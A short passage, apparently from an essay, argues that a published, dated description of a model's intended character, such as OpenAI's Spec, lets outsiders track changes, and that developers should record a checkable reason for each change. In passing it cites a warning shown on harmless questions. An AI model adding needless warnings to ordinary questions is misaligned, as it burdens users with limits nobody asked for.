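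A written description of the intended character can serve as a fixed reference in the same way, provided that the developer doesn't quietly rewrite it to match the model. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Spec with a list of changes, so outsiders can compare when a rule was removed with when the behaviour changed. Before releasing a change of manner, a developer could also record its reason and what would show that the reason was wrong. A reason like "this warning appears on harmless questions" can be checked at any time, while "users want something fresher" would justify the next change just as well, even one that brought the old manner back.
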